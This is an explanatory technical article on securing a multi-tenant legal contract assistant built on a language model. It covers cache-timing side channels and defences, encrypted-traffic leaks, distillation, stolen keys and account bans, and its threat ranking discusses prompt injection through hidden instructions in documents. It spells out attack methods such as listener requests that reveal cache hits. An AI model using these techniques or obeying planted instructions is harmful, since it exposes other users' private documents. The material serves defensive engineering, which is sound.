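The application company can restrict reuse more narrowly if the serving software allows it. vLLM, SGLang and the hosting company Fireworks all let a client limit reuse, down to a single request. The usual method is to add a salt, a secret value, to the first block's label. Each later label depends on the one before it, so requests with different salts can't reuse each other's blocks.

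A salt at the start of the prompt also prevents tenants from sharing the assistant's instructions, which contain nothing private to any tenant. Addagada proposes placing the salt where the private text begins. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the first output token would take an estimated 41 ms, which keeps 93% of the time saved by full sharing. Current servers don't offer this option, but the contract assistant's owner could get much the same effect by inserting a long random string, unique to each tenant, between the instructions and the tenant's documents. Other tenants couldn't reproduce the string, so their prompts would match only the instructions.

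Addagada tested the defence, KVGov, only in simulation. The 0% attack success rate follows from the design, since a request with the wrong salt can never find the block. The cryptographic argument is sound, but the 93% figure is an extrapolation from the timings above.

The cost of isolation depends on who repeats whose text. Chu and colleagues found that isolating every user lengthened the time to first token by 2% to 9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% on a 70-billion-parameter one. They also compared three collections of prompts:

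| Collection | Reuse of the same user's text | Reuse of other users' text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations of several turns | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| ShareGPT conversations | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Prompts for repeated tasks | 0% | 63.1% |

A lawyer who asks six questions about one contract mostly reuses text they have already sent. Isolating tenants should therefore have little effect on the contract assistant's performance, as long as tenants can still share its instructions.

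### Sharing only non-sensitive text

SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, tries to keep the benefit of sharing across customers by deciding which text is safe to share. Every new block starts private. SafeKV uses text patterns to look for items such as phone numbers, a small language model to check what the patterns miss, and the main model to judge the doubtful cases, which make up fewer than 8% of requests. The checks run in the background, so a slow check only delays sharing.

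SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as a server that isolated every user. On average, an attacker couldn't reliably distinguish cached sensitive text from uncached text in more than 94% of measurement periods. However, the small model's accuracy fell from about 97% on simple prompts to roughly 50% on long ones where sensitivity depended on context. Contracts are long, so the contract assistant would rely heavily on the slower check by the main model.

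SafeKV also monitors reuse and makes a block private again if somebody seems to be probing it. The paper gives conflicting rules for detecting probing. In one place a rise in the number of different users per cache hit is suspicious, and in another a fall is. A team that adopted the system would have to use its own traffic to decide which rule to apply.

*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the tokens that a detector marks as sensitive and shares the rest in stretches of at least 128 tokens, which can match anywhere in a prompt. A token's keys and values depend on the text before it, so some become wrong when a stretch is reused in a new context. To correct this, the system recomputes about a quarter of the tokens in each reused stretch. The first output token arrived up to 4.5 times faster than with no sharing.

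In tests with an attacker who could make unlimited guesses, cache hits revealed none of the tokens the detector had marked as sensitive. The attacker could still infer 2.2% of them exactly and 6.4% approximately from the surrounding text. Sensitive tokens that the detector missed leaked directly.

Both systems were built mainly to find personal details, but a contract's secrets may be its price, an unusual clause or, even if the text looks standard, the fact that somebody is reading it. In one of Sun and Xiao's tests for *Where the Savings Go*, a victim asked questions of an assistant that searched Wikipedia articles. The articles were public, but which passage the assistant retrieved depended on the victim's private question. An attacker who knew when the victim asked tried to identify the retrieved passage from four candidates, and was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at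 half capacity.

### Using the cache but delaying the answer

A service can also let a request use the cache, then delay the answer by the amount of time the cache saved. The delay uses no graphics processor time, so the processor can move on to the next customer's request.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) delays answers only after it detects probing. Someone reconstructing a secret has to try many different continuations of the same opening, so the system counts each user's new continuations after a sensitive opening, and the count falls over time. By default, the first continuation gets a normal answer, and a second one soon afterwards triggers the delay. The service then holds answers until about the 97th percentile of the time uncached requests take.

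The median time to first token was 150 ms for an ordinary first visit and 418 ms under attack. One attack tried to identify a hidden entity among 467 possible first tokens. It succeeded 92.4% of the time on an unprotected 14-billion-parameter model and 0.2% of the time with Mirage. Under heavy load, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as a server that isolated each tenant.

But an attacker who wants to know whether anyone has uploaded a particular draft needs only the first guess, which Mirage doesn't protect against. Mirage also keeps a separate count for each signed-in user, so an attacker with ten accounts gets ten unprotected guesses. Honest users can trigger the delay too. If the contract assistant treated each contract as a sensitive opening, a lawyer who asked two different questions about one contract in quick succession would be delayed. The extra quarter of a second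 is minor, but it would affect the people who use the product most.

Isonomy, which Sun and Xiao published in November 2026, protects the first guess too. It treats every request as separate from all others, including those from the same account, unless the application puts them in a common group. A request may use text cached by anyone, but its timing must match that of an imaginary "miss twin", the same request with access only to its own group's cache. The system works as follows:

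1. The gateway picks the server to which it would have sent the twin, ignoring any cached text outside the group.
2. It sends the real request wherever the cached text can save work, provided that the answer should be ready before the twin's.
3. It predicts when the twin would have produced its first token, from the queue on the twin's server and the amount of work in each batch.
4. It releases the real answer at about that time, with a random adjustment that hides small errors in the prediction.

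The usage record and the bill are also based on the twin. Choosing the twin's server matters because large services send requests to machines that already hold the matching text, and some machines may have longer queues than others. When Sun and Xiao skipped this step, an attacker could detect cache hits again.

Sun and Xiao measure leakage as an attacker's advantage, from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. If half the tested texts are in the cache, an attacker with advantage ε is right (1 + ε)/2 of the time. On up to eight servers, the estimated advantage reached 0.98 (99% correct) without protection, but was at most 0.07 (53.5% correct) with Isonomy. They ran fewer tests on the longest cached texts, of 16,384 tokens, so they could have missed an advantage of nearly 0.2 there.

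When customers mostly repeated their own text, Isonomy kept 98.4% of the throughput of unprotected sharing, while isolating accounts kept 94.5%. When customers shared more documents across accounts, Isonomy kept 97.7% and isolation kept 80.2%. Sun and Xiao estimate that Isonomy would keep only about 85% at very large scale, with about three-quarters of all tokens reusable, because its predictions would lead it to reject more cache hits.

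Isonomy added up to 0.25 seconds to the 90th percentile of the time to first token. In one test, it delayed requests that hit the cache by an average of 340 ms and other requests by 19 ms. Unless the application groups requests by conversation, a lawyer's follow-up question gets no speed-up from the lawyer's own previous question. Grouping restores the speed-up, and the text usually doesn't need to be hidden from anyone within the same conversation.

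These figures are for Isonomy's prediction mode. A second mode avoids prediction by replacing the skipped work with work of the same shape from other requests, so the twin's timing is real. Suitable requests are often unavailable, and in one test 39% of the tokens the servers computed were dummies. Throughput was only 1.07 to 1.26 times that of a system with no reuse.

### Leaks through other customers' requests

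Delaying the answer to a cache hit may not be enough to hide it, because the work a hit saves also shortens the queue for the requests behind it. *Where the Savings Go* describes how an attacker can exploit this.

Servers typically process requests in order, in steps with a fixed budget, such as 2,048 tokens. An attacker sends a test request containing the suspected text, followed immediately by a "listener", a small request with unrelated text. The attacker chooses their lengths so that together they exactly fill one step if the suspected text is in the cache. If it isn't, the test request uses more of the budget, part of the listener spills over into the next step, and the listener's first token arrives about 150 ms later. The attacker doesn't need the answer to the test request, so delaying that answer doesn't prevent the attack.

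On an idle server, the attack had an advantage above 0.98 even when the cached text was only 16 tokens long. Other customers' traffic makes it harder. With a 1,024-token text and a server at half capacity, the attacker had to send a burst of about 51 requests within 76 ms, and counted how many steps the requests took to finish. The advantage was still at least 0.98 on a replay of real traffic.

Base rates limit this attacker as they limit defenders. In tests at up to half capacity, the method wrongly reported a text as cached once in 782 trials, so with 95% confidence its false-positive rate is below 0.61%. At that upper limit, if only one in 1,000 suspected texts is cached, 14% of positive results would be correct. The attack is therefore better for checking a strong suspicion than for searching a long list of possible texts.

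Random delays are a poor defense against timing attacks. In simulation, Addagada found that noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms defeated one attack, but Sun and Xiao's eavesdroppers kept an advantage above 0.98 against the same noise when the cached text had 1,024 tokens or more. To cut the advantage to 0.1, the service would have to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the attack.

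Sun and Xiao argue that the problem goes deeper than any particular defence. A customer can benefit from other people's cached text only through something the customer can observe, such as a faster answer or a lower bill, and anything observable is also a signal. Let ε be the largest advantage that any customer can have in detecting whether another account sent a given text. Let k be the number of other accounts that sent it, and R the range of the benefit, so that R is 2 seconds for a delay capped at 2 seconds. Their theorem is that

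average benefit from sharing the text ≤ R × k × ε

The proof replaces the shared text with random text in one account at a time. Each replacement changes what the customer observes by at most ε, so k replacements change it by at most kε. After the last replacement, no shared text remains to benefit from.

With a cap of 2 seconds and an ε of 0.01, a customer can save at most 20 ms on average on text that one other account has sent. If 100 accounts have sent it, the limit rises to the full 2 seconds and is no longer useful. The theorem therefore allows large savings on popular text with a small leak per account. The limit is strictest for text that only one or two others have sent, which is also the text most likely to be private. If ε is zero, the customer saves nothing, however many others have sent the text.

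The theorem assumes that customers stay within their rate limits and that the attacker doesn't use the victim's account. It also assumes that the victim's behaviour doesn't reveal the text in other ways, such as through the length of the answers. ε covers the worst case, including a server used only by the attacker and the victim.

A provider can still keep the savings for itself, as extra capacity. To prevent them from affecting the timing of queued requests at all, it could pause whenever a cache hit let it skip work. But it knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to pause slightly too long at every step that might contain a hit. In Sun and Xiao's illustration, the excess adds up to the 68 ms saved by a 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, and then keeps growing.

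Isonomy, by the same two researchers, accepts most of this. Its customers don't get faster answers from strangers' cached text, but the provider keeps the capacity that caching saves. Queued requests can still move up the queue when another request hits the cache, but Sun and Xiao argue that customers of a large service can't detect this. To test it, they sent three commercial APIs requests that contained, at random, either a very long prompt or one of 64 tokens, and tried to tell which it was from the timing of small requests sent just before and after.

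| Service | Advantage from the request's own timing | Advantage from a request sent just after | Upper limit for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Gemini | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

The other requests revealed nothing measurable. A cache hit saves less work than these long prompts added, so it should be even harder to detect. Sun and Xiao put the limit for detecting a hit at 0.074, twice the largest value in the last column.

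This is good evidence for large services, which spread requests over many machines, but it covers only the models, routes and timing measures tested. A burst of requests sized to fit a server's steps might reveal more. A company that hosts its own model on two or four graphics processors is much closer to the laboratory conditions in which the listeners succeeded. It would be safer isolating tenants with salts, as Sun and Xiao recommend in *Where the Savings Go*, than relying on delays. A company that rents its model can repeat the test on its own provider, since any customer can run it on the APIs.

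| Defence | What can still leak | Speed or throughput | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | Nothing through the cache | Under half of unprotected throughput, if three-quarters of tokens are reusable | Estimate for large clusters |
| Sharing within an account | Text from other requests in the account | 80% to 95% of unprotected throughput | Two servers |
| Salt where private text begins (KVGov) | Use of the shared opening | 93% of the time saved by full sharing | Simulation and extrapolation only |
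| SafeKV | Text wrongly judged safe, and who uses safe text | 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of isolating each user | One server with eight processors |
| CachePrune | The same, plus guesses from context | First token up to 4.5 times faster than with no sharing | One processor |
| Mirage | Each user's first guess, and probably savings passed to queued requests | About 1.6 times the throughput of isolating each tenant | Working server |
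| Isonomy, prediction mode | Savings passed to queued requests, if customers can detect them | About 98% of unprotected throughput | Throughput on two servers, leakage on up to eight |

The throughput figures have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Isolation also appears to reduce performance much more in the SafeKV and Mirage tests than in Isonomy's, probably because more of the reuse in those tests was between customers.

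### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone on the same office Wi-Fi or at an internet provider can learn about a conversation without an account on the service. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the time it was sent. If a service streams one token per packet, with a fixed amount of other data, the packet's size reveals the token's length. "The supplier must pay" would appear as packets with 3, 9, 5 and 4 characters of text, counting the spaces. A long sequence of these lengths fits few sentences that make sense in a given context.

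In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried to identify a conversation's topic rather than its words. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timing of streamed answers to two sets of questions, one about a sensitive topic such as money laundering and the other about unrelated subjects. The classifiers separated the two sets almost perfectly for many of the 28 models tested. Even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the sensitive topic, they could often identify 5% to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm.

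That recall may be enough for someone monitoring a whole network, who can miss most conversations and still identify some people with confidence, though it would be poor for a security team trying to stop attacks. A classifier trained in the lab would probably do worse on real traffic, where differing contract lengths, follow-up questions and changes to the model alter the pattern. But an observer interested in one law firm could collect training examples by becoming a customer of the assistant the firm uses.

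McDonald and Bar Or tested three remedies: padding packets with random data, sending tokens in batches, and injecting fake packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it.

Padding costs little and causes almost no delay. If the contract assistant added a random 0 to 32 bytes to each token of a 500-token answer, the average answer would grow by 8 kilobytes, or 8 gigabytes a day over a million daily answers. But random padding hides the length of individual tokens better than the length of the whole answer. The total padding per answer would have a standard deviation of only about 210 bytes, so an observer could subtract the average and still estimate the answer's length. Padding every packet to the same size avoids this, but an observer could still count the packets to learn how many tokens the answer has, and neither method hides timing.

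Sending tokens in batches of 20 adds a delay of about 0.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. For a 500-token answer, an observer then sees 25 packet sizes instead of 500, each covering 20 tokens. A service that already holds batches of this size for an output check gets this protection with no further delay. Turning streaming off hides more, but the user then waits ten seconds for the first word, and the observer still learns the total length and time.

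To hide the timing within an answer as well, a service can send packets of equal size at fixed intervals and fill them with dummy data when the model falls behind. It has to send tokens more slowly than the model usually generates them, or it will often need dummy data. Sending 20 tokens every half second, for example, would stretch a 500-token answer from 10 seconds to 12.5. An observer could still estimate the answer's length by counting packets, unless the service also padded every answer to one of a few standard lengths.

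The application company has to apply these measures itself, even if its model provider already does. An observer near the lawyer sees the traffic from the contract assistant's servers, not the traffic between those servers and the provider. If the assistant removes the padding from the provider's stream and forwards each token as it arrives, it exposes the token lengths again.

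## Throttling, verification and account bans

Padding and cache isolation apply equally to every customer, so the service doesn't have to identify the attacker. Guard classifiers and usage comparisons single out particular accounts, but they usually give only a probability that an account is hostile. The service then needs a response it can justify even if the suspicion proves wrong.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to act on suspicion alone, by warning a user or by throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating access. A service could choose from these responses:

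| Response | Cost to an attacker | Cost to a wrongly suspected customer | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and watch | None yet | None, unless staff read private requests | Nothing to undo |
| Slow down answers | Little | A wait on every question | Immediate |
| Lower the limits | More accounts, or more time | None below the limit, a stalled project above it | Immediate |
| Ask for verification | A false identity, or the loss of the account | Minutes to days, and some customers give up | Easy, except for customers who have left |
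| Withhold a feature | Often the very thing the attacker wants | Worse answers or a broken product | Quick, if the customer knows about it |
| Suspend | All access until a review | All access, and perhaps a missed deadline | Needs a review |
| Ban | The account and any money left in it | The service and stored work | Needs a successful appeal |

Slowing answers hinders lawyers more than distillers, because a lawyer has to wait for each answer while a distiller's software can run unattended. Each account in Lee's simulated distillation campaigns makes about 132 requests a day. If an answer takes five seconds, the account is busy for 11 minutes a day. Adding ten seconds to every answer raises that to 33 minutes, and the distiller still gets all 132 answers.

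Mild responses are useful because they require less certainty. Suppose that ignoring a distiller costs the contract assistant's owner $500 and wrongly banning a customer costs $1,000. An identity check takes $20 of an honest customer's time and stops half of all distillers. If p is the probability that an account belongs to a distiller, the expected costs are

ignore: 500p

check: 20(1 − p) + 250p

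ban: 1,000(1 − p)

The check has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 7% and 80%. Without the check, the owner would have to ignore every account with p below 67% and ban the rest.

Withholding a feature can be almost as mild. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can send a request blocked by a safety classifier to another, often less capable, model. The response names the model that answered, and for about an hour the service sends later requests in that conversation straight to it. The restriction then ends without the user having to appeal. But the user waits for both attempts the first time, and gets a refusal if the second model is overloaded. Developers who don't use this option still learn why they got no answer. When Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguards visible, it told Fortune (2026) that flagged API requests would return a reason.

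### Rate limits

Most rate limits use a token bucket. The "tokens" are permits to send requests and have nothing to do with tokens of text, so "credits" is a clearer word. Each account has a bucket that holds up to B credits and refills at r credits an hour. A request uses one credit, and the service refuses or delays requests when the bucket is empty. The most requests that an account can make in t hours is therefore

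B + rt

With B = 20 and r = 5, a lawyer can ask 20 questions in quick succession and then one every 12 minutes, up to 140 in the first 24 hours. The contract assistant's average user asks 25 a day and would rarely notice the limit. Lee's simulated distiller would be unaffected because its software can spread 132 requests over the day. Lee's heavy honest user makes almost as many requests, 125 a day, but in sessions of 25, and would run out of credits near the end of a busy session.

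Counting requests also ignores their size. Say the model costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. A question with 1,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer costs 0.7 cents. The same question about a 100,000-token contract costs 20.5 cents, about 29 times as much. A limit on tokens reflects that difference better, and a limit on money also accounts for the higher price of output. The length of an answer is unknown when the service accepts the request, but the service can set aside the cost of the longest permitted answer and return the unused part afterwards. Otherwise, an attacker could start a thousand requests before any of them counted against the limit.

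Per-account limits do little against campaigns with thousands of accounts. During the campaign that OpenAI disrupted, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests on July 24 and 25, 2026, an average of fewer than four each, according to 日本時事新聞. Any limit low enough to stop them would also block nearly all other users.

Larger campaigns can add accounts. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million requests between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million in a day. At 140 requests per account, that peak would need about 21,400 accounts, close to the size of the largest proxy network Anthropic has described. Halving the limit would double the number of accounts needed but also interrupt many more lawyers. Making accounts harder to obtain raises the distiller's costs without restricting established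 customers.

A service can also make linked accounts share one rate limit, so that new accounts bring no extra requests once the service has linked them. The limit has to rise with the number of genuine users, though, or a law firm with 20 lawyers behind one office network would get one person's allowance.

### Stolen keys and inflated bills

Some attackers use stolen API keys instead of opening accounts. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and anyone who has it can send requests at the customer's expense. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, as KIberblick summarises it, describes a market in stolen access. The keys most often come from legitimate customers who accidentally left them in public code, app packages, software containers or chatbots. The provider's records attribute the thief's activity to the key's owner, and Anthropic's commercial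 terms make customers responsible for everything done under their accounts.

Thieves use stolen credentials quickly. Lee cites an experiment in which the security company Pillar Security set up decoy AI services and recorded about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days. The first misuse came nine minutes after an attacker obtained a credential, which suggests that a daily review of spending is too slow. Because decoys are meant to attract attacks, the session count is weak evidence of how often thieves reach real services. Even careful companies can lose keys. Lee reports that in March 2026 attackers hid a credential stealer in builds of LiteLLM, which connects applications to different model providers, and of the security scanner Trivy.

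At the prices above, a thief who sent five questions a second about 100,000-token contracts would run up a bill of about $3,700 an hour, or nearly $89,000 in a day. A spending cap limits the loss but lets a thief shut down the service. If the contract assistant normally costs $7,000 a day, its owner might set the cap at $14,000 to allow for busy days. On a normal day, a thief could then use up the remaining $7,000, and the cap would cut off all 2,000 tenants. An attacker who wants to damage the company might do this on purpose.

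KIberblick recommends separate keys for production, testing and benchmarks, so the owner can turn off one without stopping the others. Each key can also have its own cap where the provider supports it. A test key with typical charges of $10 a day could have a cap of $50, which would keep losses small if someone stole it. The production key still needs a high cap, so the owner should keep it only on the company's servers and set alerts for unusual hourly spending.

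An attacker can also raise the bill without a key. If tenants pay a flat subscription for the contract assistant, a user whose script asks 1,000 questions a day about very long contracts costs the owner $205 a day. A hidden instruction in a document could make the assistant search the archive repeatedly, so the owner should also limit each task's steps and cost.

### Making attacks more expensive

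In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022) proposed requiring the user's computer to solve a puzzle before the service releases an answer. A common puzzle is to find a number that, when combined with a given text and hashed, produces a result starting with n zero bits. Each guess works with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the user needs 2ⁿ guesses on average, while the service can check the solution with one calculation.

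One system set harder computational puzzles for queries that revealed more about the model, using tools from differential privacy to measure how much each query revealed. In tests on image classifiers, it multiplied attackers' computation by up to 100 and ordinary users' by at most two.

These results probably don't carry over to today's language models. A distiller's question about penalty clauses may reveal no more than a lawyer's, so there is little basis for giving it a harder puzzle. If the difficulty depends on an account's past queries instead, a distiller can reset it by opening a new account. Computation is also cheap for a company that trains AI models. If every puzzle took 100 seconds on a processor core that costs three cents an hour, the 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's campaign would have cost about $11,000 more. Some websites use similar puzzles to slow down automated scrapers,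 but no large provider of language models is known to require them.

The closest equivalent in use is a charge for blocked requests. Anthropic resumed charging for some of them on September 24, 2026, according to 许, who adds that accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also get tighter usage limits. The charge depends on why the classifier blocked the request:

| Reason for a refusal before any output | Charged |
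|---|---|
| Biological harm | Yes |
| Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Yes |
| Harm through hacking | No |
| Other general harms | No |

Anthropic says it charges in the categories where it measures few false positives. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already sent, whatever the category.

If each attempt costs a cent and one in 100 succeeds, collecting 100,000 pieces of reasoning would cost $100,000 if blocked attempts were charged, compared with $1,000 if they were free. Charging for blocked attempts is therefore a much larger deterrent than the puzzles, though a well-funded laboratory could still afford it, and a thief using somebody else's key would pay nothing.

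At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the contract assistant would have 1,000 requests wrongly blocked each day and be charged $10 for them. The lost answers would matter more than the money. But the errors may not be spread evenly. Anthropic says that requiring a "reasoning" field in the output is a common cause of reasoning-extraction refusals. If the contract assistant's developers added such a field to every request, the service might refuse and charge for all of them. Refusals also count against rate limits, and Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this type of refusal, so the developers would have to rewrite the prompt.

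Other providers' charges may be less visible. In *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains of being charged for the model's entire refusal, including its reasoning, when nothing in the response shows that a safety measure caused it. The user says that blocked requests to the previous version cost nothing.

### Current bans and identity checks

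Anthropic has reportedly banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after their attacks began. Anthropic found that proxy networks replace each banned account with a new one, so faster bans reduce the number of accounts running at once. A network that opens 1,000 accounts a day has about 30,000 running at once if each lasts 30 days, but only about 83 if each lasts two hours. Anthropic has given the two-hour figure for only some accounts, and the ones that last longest probably collect most of the data.

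OpenAI closes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the number rose sharply in the summer of 2026. The company looks for links between accounts and closes whole groups together. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), the aim is to make distillers collect less data, more slowly and at a higher cost. Closing a whole group stops a distiller from continuing with the remaining accounts, but if a link is wrong, an honest customer can lose an account because of what somebody else did.

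Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has also required companies to pass a review and get approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. A company that only builds the models into its own product, like the contract assistant's owner, doesn't need approval. The rule shifts some of the work of identifying users to resellers. It should make open resale harder, but secret proxy networks already break the rules and have no reason to apply for approval.

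Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and startups because fraudsters used these routes most often. In early November 2026, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). A card limit doesn't affect most customers, but a family or small firm that pays for several people with one card could reach it. Stricter document checks probably fall hardest on students and new companies, which have the fewest records to show. Anthropic's announcement does not include the number of genuine applicants who failed the checks or gave up.

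Anthropic estimated in its stock-market filing that customers who broke any of its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That gives the company a financial reason to avoid banning large customers by mistake, but little reason to take the same care with someone on a $20 subscription.

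### Mistaken bans and appeals

Most of the public evidence of mistaken bans comes from the people banned. On November 24, 2026, an anonymous Hacker News user wrote that Anthropic had accused the user's company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said the company trained no models and suspected that its automated benchmarks, which run whenever its developers change their AI settings, had prompted the accusation. KIberblick points out that the user published no evidence and didn't return to the discussion, and that Anthropic had not commented publicly. The user's explanation is plausible because benchmarks can look like distillation, but a company that was distilling could give the same explanation.

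In *Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the developer of a chat app reports losing access for "distillation", along with a personal ChatGPT account, and waiting four days without a reply to an appeal. The developer argues that distillation through the app should be impossible because the server accepts only requests signed by the app and limits how many each user can make. But a signature doesn't show what a user does with the answers, so a customer may have been distilling the model without the developer's knowledge. In another post on the forum, *Working hard to undersanding working of api, openai blocks your access*, a user reports the same accusation and claims to have only been learning how the service worked.

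机器之心 collected complaints about a wave of OpenAI bans on November 8. Many came from people who had shared accounts, resold access or used cheaper regional prices, but some said they had broken no rule. OpenAI had made no public statement about the bans. The outlet also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for reverse engineering, then restored the account after 11 days with an apology, which is stronger evidence of a mistake.

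These cases show that mistakes happen, but not how often. Distillers have an incentive to claim innocence, and many wrongly banned customers never post about it. If OpenAI closes 10,000 accounts in a week and 1% of the closures are mistakes, 100 honest customers lose access, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that rate from 0.1% or 5%. Successful appeals would give a lower limit on the number of mistakes. Having a second investigator review a random sample of bans, without knowing the first one's conclusions, would give a better estimate.

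Developers need to know the specific accusation to appeal a ban. If the notice says only "distillation", an honest developer has almost nothing to investigate. A date, a key and a rough description of the traffic would let the developer find the benchmark or stolen key responsible. Providers have some reason to be vague, since distillers could use the details to work out how they were caught. Providers could still disclose the key and the hours of activity, which would reveal little about the detection method.

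A deadline of 24 hours is too short if the accusation arrives on a Friday evening. Lowering the account's limits during the review would contain the harm and give the customer time to reply. The provider can also let suspended customers download their stored work, unless the files are dangerous. Customers should keep logs that show which program sent each request and why. KIberblick also suggests testing a second provider before an emergency.

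### Should only suspicious accounts face friction?

Restricting only suspicious accounts works well for identity checks. Suppose 100 of the contract assistant's 40,000 users are attackers, and a detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It flags 95 attackers and 399 honest users, so four in five of the people checked are honest. But if 5% of honest users leave when asked for identification, checking only flagged users loses about 20 of them, while checking everyone loses about 2,000.

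The same detector would be a poor basis for bans because it would remove four honest users for every attacker. False alarms also tend to recur for the same users, so the service should record who has already passed a check. But it shouldn't exempt those accounts permanently, because someone could steal one later.

The rule also assumes that attackers use their own accounts. A stolen account may have years of normal payments and a verified owner, so it looks trustworthy until the thief starts using it. If the service then bans the account, the thief moves on to another key and the owner loses access. It is better to revoke the key and contact the owner through details already on file, which a thief who has only the key can't change. In a browser session, the service can ask the user to sign in again with a second factor, such as a code from the owner's phone. This takes the owner a few seconds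 and stops a thief who has only the password.

Identity checks don't help against an instruction hidden in an honest user's contract, or when a reseller's honest and dishonest customers share an account.

Some protection therefore has to cover accounts that nobody suspects. Spending caps, limits on the number of steps in a task and expiring keys are suitable because honest customers rarely notice them and they limit the damage in the first minutes after a theft, before there is enough evidence to detect it.

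## Choosing controls for a service: a worked example

Spending caps and expiring keys affect honest customers so little that a company can adopt them without much analysis. Most other defences draw on the same few milliseconds of acceptable delay, the same reviewers' time and the same users' patience, so the company has to choose them together.

The contract assistant's owner should start by deciding what it can afford. All the company's figures in this example are invented, and measured figures come with the name of whoever measured them. The limits are:

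- 800 ms to the first token at P95, of which security may take 50 ms
- 200 users a day wrongly refused an answer or blocked from an action (0.5% of 40,000)
- 10 reviewer hours a day
- $350 a day for extra computing, or 5% of the model bill

Without security checks, P95 is 740 ms.

If two checks run one after the other and each exceeds its allowance on 5% of requests, up to 10% of requests can exceed the combined allowance. This is why adding the P95 figures for separate checks doesn't give a P95 for the whole. To guarantee the total at P95, each check has to stay within its allowance on 97.5% of requests.

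### Ranking the threats

The company estimates what each threat would cost in a year without defences, counting $20,000 for every leaked contract:

| Threat | Incidents a year (invented) | Loss per incident (invented) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the assistant email contracts to a stranger | 100 | $100,000 | $10,000,000 |
| A search returns a contract that the user may not read | 200 | $20,000 | $4,000,000 |
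| A hidden line distorts advice | 100 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| A thief uses a stolen key | 2 | $89,000 | $178,000 |
| The model provider suspends the whole service because of one user | 0.2 | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| A competitor copies the assistant's skills | 0.1 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| A tenant detects another tenant's document from response times | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The top of the ranking doesn't depend on precise figures. The expected loss from copying would have to be 200 times as high to equal the expected loss from hijacked emails. The company rents its model, and a competitor can rent the same one, so the tenants' documents matter far more than the model.

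Public incident records are a poor source for the second column because they come from services that already have defences. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks to language-model applications. It would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. Victims may also fail to notice a hidden instruction. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that incident data made up 25% of the ranking's weight and a community vote made up most of the rest.

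### A guard that breaks the limits

An obvious defence against the first threat is a guard classifier that checks every question and the retrieved passages before the model runs. Suppose it takes 120 ms at P95 and wrongly refuses 0.5% of requests. The delay is plausible, since Majhi and colleagues say that guards on graphics processors usually take tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

The guard uses more than twice the delay allowance. Running it alongside the model would solve the delay problem, but it would still refuse 5,000 legitimate requests a day. If these errors were spread randomly across users, they would affect about 4,700 people, against a limit of 200. If they were clustered, with ten refusals for each affected user, they would affect 500 people, which is still over the limit. To be sure of meeting the limit, the guard would need a false-positive rate of no more than 0.02% of requests.

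The company can instead scan each document once, when a user uploads it. Suppose users upload 50,000 documents a day, each about 10,000 tokens long. Splitting them into 500-token pieces produces a million pieces a day. If each piece takes the 24 ms that Majhi and colleagues measured for their small neural network, scanning a document takes about half a second. Assuming the service already needs three seconds to extract and index the text, the scan adds no delay to the first answer. One machine could do the day's scanning in under seven hours, but most uploads arrive during office hours, so the company rents two for $48 a day.

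Judging documents piece by piece increases false positives. If the scan wrongly flags 1% of pieces, it flags about 18% of documents. A general-purpose model then rereads the 10,000 flagged pieces with the surrounding clauses, at an assumed cost of $25 a day. It has to clear 98.5% of them to reduce the number of wrongly flagged documents to 150. This model also reads the attacker's text, so the company gives it no tools and accepts only a one-word verdict.

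When both checks flag the passage, the assistant leaves it out of the prompt and shows it to the lawyer, who can restore it. The assistant can't send anything during that task. If the alarm is false, the lawyer loses a minute or two but still gets an answer.

If the first check catches 90% of hidden instructions and the second confirms 90% of those, 19 of the year's 100 hijackings still get through. Skilled attackers would get more through. Ordinary code therefore lets the assistant attach only documents that the lawyer has selected for the current task. Emails to new addresses may also need confirmation.

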